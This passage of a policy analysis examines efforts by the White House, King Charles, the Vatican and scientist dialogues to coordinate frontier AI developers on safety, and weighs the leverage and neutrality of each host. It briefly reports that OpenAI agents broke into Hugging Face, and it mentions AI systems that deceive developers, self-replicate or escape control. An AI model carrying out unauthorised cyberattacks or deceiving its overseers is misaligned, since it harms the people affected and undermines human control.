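Washington also has business with the signatories. In December 2025 officials met Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies to plan the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for bringing AI into the Energy Department and the science agencies, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025). The government also arranged to receive 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from sales of its H20 chip in China, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Trump later announced a 25 percent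 share of sales there of the more advanced H200, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). These arrangements give Washington a financial interest in Nvidia's exports to China, the country it wants the other signatories to outpace.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for antitrust, is investigating some of the same companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. A senior official confirmed the inquiry the day after the signing, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported.

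FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) links the task force to the December meeting. Because Ferguson holds both positions, a company that told the task force frankly how its controls had failed might be helping the FTC build a case against it. By contrast, Cardinal Samorè could ask Argentina and Chile for their real positions because he had no power to use the answers against them.

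The inquiry may also make the accord harder to ignore. If a company publicly promises an independent audit and fails to arrange one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive, and its investigations can end in civil penalties. This would raise *L* in the earlier formula, the company's loss if others discover a breach, although the accord itself sets no penalty. It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such a case against companies that the president had just praised.

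### Whom the accord protects

AI Central sees the accord as a way for the largest companies to write their own future regulation. If Congress turned the four commitments into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers and those that release their models openly would have to pay for teams, auditors and board committees. According to the blog, Ferguson has called the developers' safety campaign an attempt to shut out competitors.

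So far the accord imposes no costs on companies that did not sign it. The danger is that a law could copy it without exempting small developers, but legislators were already working on similar rules. Crowell & Moring mention safety audits in Illinois, a California process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that contains many of the same principles. A law that applied only to developers of the most capable models would address much of the objection.

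Supporters of the format can reply that only the White House could have brought these six companies together. The four companies named in the lawsuit had endorsed some form of pacing, but Meta and Nvidia were not among them. Huang still had good reasons to attend because the US government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips. Developers largely stayed away from the UN dialogue in July, where governments had much less to offer them.

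Yet all six had already signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop developing a model that was too dangerous. Britain and South Korea obtained those signatures without power over most of the companies. The White House's real advantage is that it can call the companies back, as it did in December, and penalize them if they refuse. It has not yet used that power to ask for anything Huang would oppose.

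## AI meetings convened by a monarch, the Vatican and private bodies

In 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI accepted invitations from King Charles III, Pope Leo XIV and the charities that organise scientific meetings. None of these hosts can regulate AI developers or offer them contracts.

### The meeting at Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026 King Charles opened a private AI meeting at Dumfries House, the mansion in Scotland where his charity, The King's Foundation, has its headquarters. The meeting was already being planned when Amodei published his first essay on pacing five days earlier. On 8 September, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that about 30 people would attend. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting.

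The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar and British AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Anthropic and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also attended. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented but gave no details. According to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese guest chaired China's expert committee on AI governance. That guest could therefore speak about Chinese policy but not for a Chinese developer.

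A royal official had told Politico that the king would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". In his opening speech, however, the king called the substance and pace of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Huang, who spoke next, kept to his usual position that each company should hold back a product that is not safe enough.

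Newsit.gr reported the same day that the king took no part in the talks that followed. His absence made it easier for guests to disagree, since nobody had to contradict a monarch in person. It also left Ditchley in charge of the discussion.

The programme for the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) sets out Ditchley's usual confidentiality rule. Participants speak in a personal capacity and may use the substance of what they hear, but may never tell an outsider who said it. If the same rule applied in Scotland, Huang could have explored a concession without committing Nvidia to it, but outsiders would be unable to learn which company resisted what. Reporter.gr wrote that nobody expected binding agreements and that the aim was to set a direction.

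### Ten principles and no signatures

Ditchley continued the discussions in private and published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, eleven weeks after the meeting. According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Other principles are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that society should share its benefits and burdens fairly.

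News reports paraphrase one important principle differently. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), humans keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions, while according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, humans must always be in control. A company whose agent had escaped its control could satisfy the first version by accepting responsibility, but it would already have violated the second.

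It is also unclear who accepted the principles. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that leading companies had "agreed" them. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) uses weaker wording. It refers to people who "contributed to the development" of the text and mentions participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said that his company welcomed the principles. Neither contributing to the principles nor welcoming them commits a company to following them.

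Ditchley says it did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. A developer that concealed an incident would not clearly breach any of the ten principles. The one on honesty and transparency concerns how companies design AI, and contains nothing specific about what they must report to each other.

The principles reflect the king's interests. He has campaigned for the environment for decades, and they require AI to serve the environment as well as people. The King's Foundation also stresses "the wisdom of the natural world" in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). AI executives would probably not have given nature this much space in a document of their own. A convener without leverage can therefore affect what a text covers, at least where the guests have little reason to object.

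### Britain as an honest broker

According to Reporter.gr, the king's invitation was part of the British government's effort to present itself as an honest broker between the United States and China. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain could convene such meetings partly because it does not compete with the two leading powers.

Britain still has a large stake in the industry. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI has promised to invest in a research centre there, and only the United States and China attracted more private AI investment in 2025. Hiru News' *King Charles meets with US tech leaders* reported that the king met Huang, Jeff Bezos and other technology leaders during his state visit to the United States, while Britain was advertising itself as a destination for their companies. A government that wants these investments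 has a reason not to press the investors too hard.

Britain would also have its own interest in any talks it convened on outside testing, because it wants access to models, which developers can refuse. Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute, or to any other institute outside the United States, for testing before release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that countries other than the US and China might one day lose access to the most advanced AI altogether. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has suggested that an independent global authority based in Britain could approve models for use around the world.

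Beijing has more reasons for doubt. Britain is a close American ally, and Ditchley has traditionally worked to improve relations between the United States and Europe. In the outline of its 2025 conference on AI and national security, Ditchley stressed the ability of "allied democracies" to coordinate (Ditchley Foundation, 2025), and most of the participants came from the US and Europe. That was reasonable for a conference on Western security, but a Chinese official would not consider its organiser neutral. In December, all six companies named in Ditchley's list of contributors were American or American-owned.

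The palace never published a full guest list for the September meeting, so outsiders cannot be sure whom the organisers left out. Press reports do not list Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer among the attendees. Before the meeting, Il Foglio's *AI goes to court* (2026) noted that Britain's position on regulation was unclear, which may have helped it attract companies that disagreed with one another.

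Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies that includes the US and China, in January 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester the following November. "Humans have to remain in control of this technology," he said. Eleven days earlier, Trump had promised to block any global regulation, so Burnham will be asking the US to change its position, and he will also need China's trust.

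### The Pope asks for institutions

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI. He called for robust regulation, asked developers to work for the common good instead of profit, and warned against leaving control of AI to "a few".

In July the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Adibuah (2026), in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*, reported that more than 200 laureates, academics and innovators were attending. They planned to finish at Rome's city hall by drafting a declaration on peace in the age of AI and autonomous weapons. Nobel laureates can make such a declaration hard to ignore, but they do not control the weapons it concerns.

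On 30 October the Pope addressed a smaller Vatican meeting of AI researchers and experts. He told them that the ethical principles were already known and that the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice, the Associated Press reported. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and "clear mechanisms of accountability", including remedies for people whom AI harms. Ditchley published ten principles five weeks later, but by the Pope's reasoning, finding institutions to apply such principles was more urgent.

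In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles on subjects such as transparency and accountability. As with the Dumfries House text, nobody audits the companies that endorsed it.

The Holy See does not develop AI and gains nothing if one company overtakes another. It also had no stake in the Beagle Channel dispute, but there it could appeal to two Catholic publics. The Chinese leadership is officially atheist, and the Holy See has long had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. Pope Leo is also American. He might still host Chinese scientists successfully, though the Chinese government would probably prefer another mediator for talks in which it takes part itself.

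### A campaigning co-organiser and an unhappy guest

The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

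The institute therefore favours a particular outcome, and Huang could reasonably suspect that a meeting it helped to organise would lead to a call for a halt, even if the Pope asked only for oversight. A rival of xAI might also ask about the institute's funding. Musk gave it $10 million for safety research in 2015, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin made a much larger gift in 2021. Musk's donation is weak evidence of favouritism, because he made it long before he founded xAI.

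Kydd's work on credibility implies that a sceptical developer would learn little if the institute warned that a new model was dangerous, but more if it declared one safe. A convener with a campaigning partner can reduce this problem by giving the technical assessment to someone else and letting the partner pay for the room or help with invitations. The Vatican would also need to say publicly which of these jobs the partner was doing.

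The Vatican's relations with Anthropic raise the opposite suspicion, that it is too close to one company. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, received an advance copy of the encyclical and was due to take part in its launch. He was alarmed by the Pope's position against AI consciousness and proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), relaying a New York Times report. He decided to support the launch anyway and felt responsible for voicing his concerns.

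The report describes a disagreement but no bargaining over the wording. The episode is mixed evidence of partiality. Anthropic had early access and a place at the event, which its competitors could resent. But the Pope did not soften his view to please a guest. In October he repeated that machines are tools, not persons, and that nobody should grant them legal status. He seems more committed to a doctrine than to a company. A developer that takes the possibility of AI consciousness seriously would have to accept a host who has already decided the question.

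Ditchley relies on donations from philanthropists, foundations and organisations, so the same questions apply to it. Guests at the December reception included Stephen Schwarzman, whose investment firm, Blackstone, owns large data-centre businesses and profits when AI developers expand. His presence does not prove that he influenced the text, and conveners could easily settle many such doubts by publishing who paid for a meeting and who saw the drafts.

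### Scientists from China and the West

Researchers from China, the United States and other countries have met unofficially since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, the Ditchley Foundation's country house. The foundation describes its session with Berkeley and Chinese participants that year as a preliminary discussion for the Bletchley summit.

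At most a few dozen people attend each meeting. They talk for two or three days and publish a short joint statement, which participants sign as individuals. At Ditchley Park, they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice in September 2024, they called for international emergency arrangements and research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about systems that deceive their developers.

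Their most specific statement, issued in Beijing in March 2024, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own or mislead its makers about any of this. OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks, which no one had agreed to enforce, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

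The organisers have views of their own. FAR AI, an American non-profit devoted to AI safety, helped to run the early meetings, and its offshoot, the Safe AI Forum, took over the series. FAR AI has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Chinese participants might worry about the American funding, and Anthropic's American competitors might worry about the connection to Anthropic. Having Chinese scientists as co-convenors and meeting in Beijing and Shanghai addresses the first concern better than the second.

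At least one phrase from the dialogues may have reached governments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul warned of AI systems that replicate "without explicit human approval or permission", which closely resembles the wording of the Beijing statement. But Western evaluators had been testing for autonomous replication since 2023, so the ministers' drafters could have taken the idea from them. China, whose scientists had helped write the Beijing statement, did not sign the Seoul one.

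Private mediators have brought companies into similar talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had held two confidential meetings in Geneva in 2023. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The unofficial talks may have helped bring it about, but the two governments had their own reasons to meet, and the order of events does not establish which mattered.

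### How to recognise influence

So far, conveners without leverage have succeeded mainly in bringing people together and getting them to agree on wording. The king got Huang, Hassabis and a Chinese policy adviser to the same meeting two months after developers had largely ignored the UN dialogue. Scientists from rival countries have named specific capabilities that worry them all. But no developer is known to have delayed a model, given an evaluator access or reported an incident because of any of these meetings.

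A simple comparison of attendees with non-attendees could overstate or understate a meeting's effect. Suppose that ten developers attend a meeting and ten do not. Before the meeting, six of the attendees and two of the others already publish their incidents. A year later, eight attendees and four of the others do. The number rose by two in each group, so the figures give no sign that the meeting had any effect, although comparing only the later figures would make it seem to have doubled the number.

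The timing of real commitments creates the same difficulty. Five days before it went to Dumfries House, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. If the company hires an external auditor by the end of December, the White House deadline will explain that better than the king's principles.

Better evidence would be a proposal whose path from a meeting into policy is documented, such as the sealed seismic stations that went from a Pugwash meeting into Soviet policy within three months. An official could also testify that a private meeting had changed a government's position. The most convincing evidence would be a company accepting a cost that it had previously refused and that no government had demanded, such as Nvidia supporting limits on chip sales to developers that conceal incidents.

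Ditchley could make its influence easier to judge by asking each contributor whether it endorses the principles and, a year later, what it has changed as a result. The principles could also reach official talks, since Ollie Ilott, who leads the prime minister's AI Taskforce, attended the December reception, and Britain will soon be preparing a text for the G20. If the principle on human control reappears in Manchester, its wording will show which version governments accepted.
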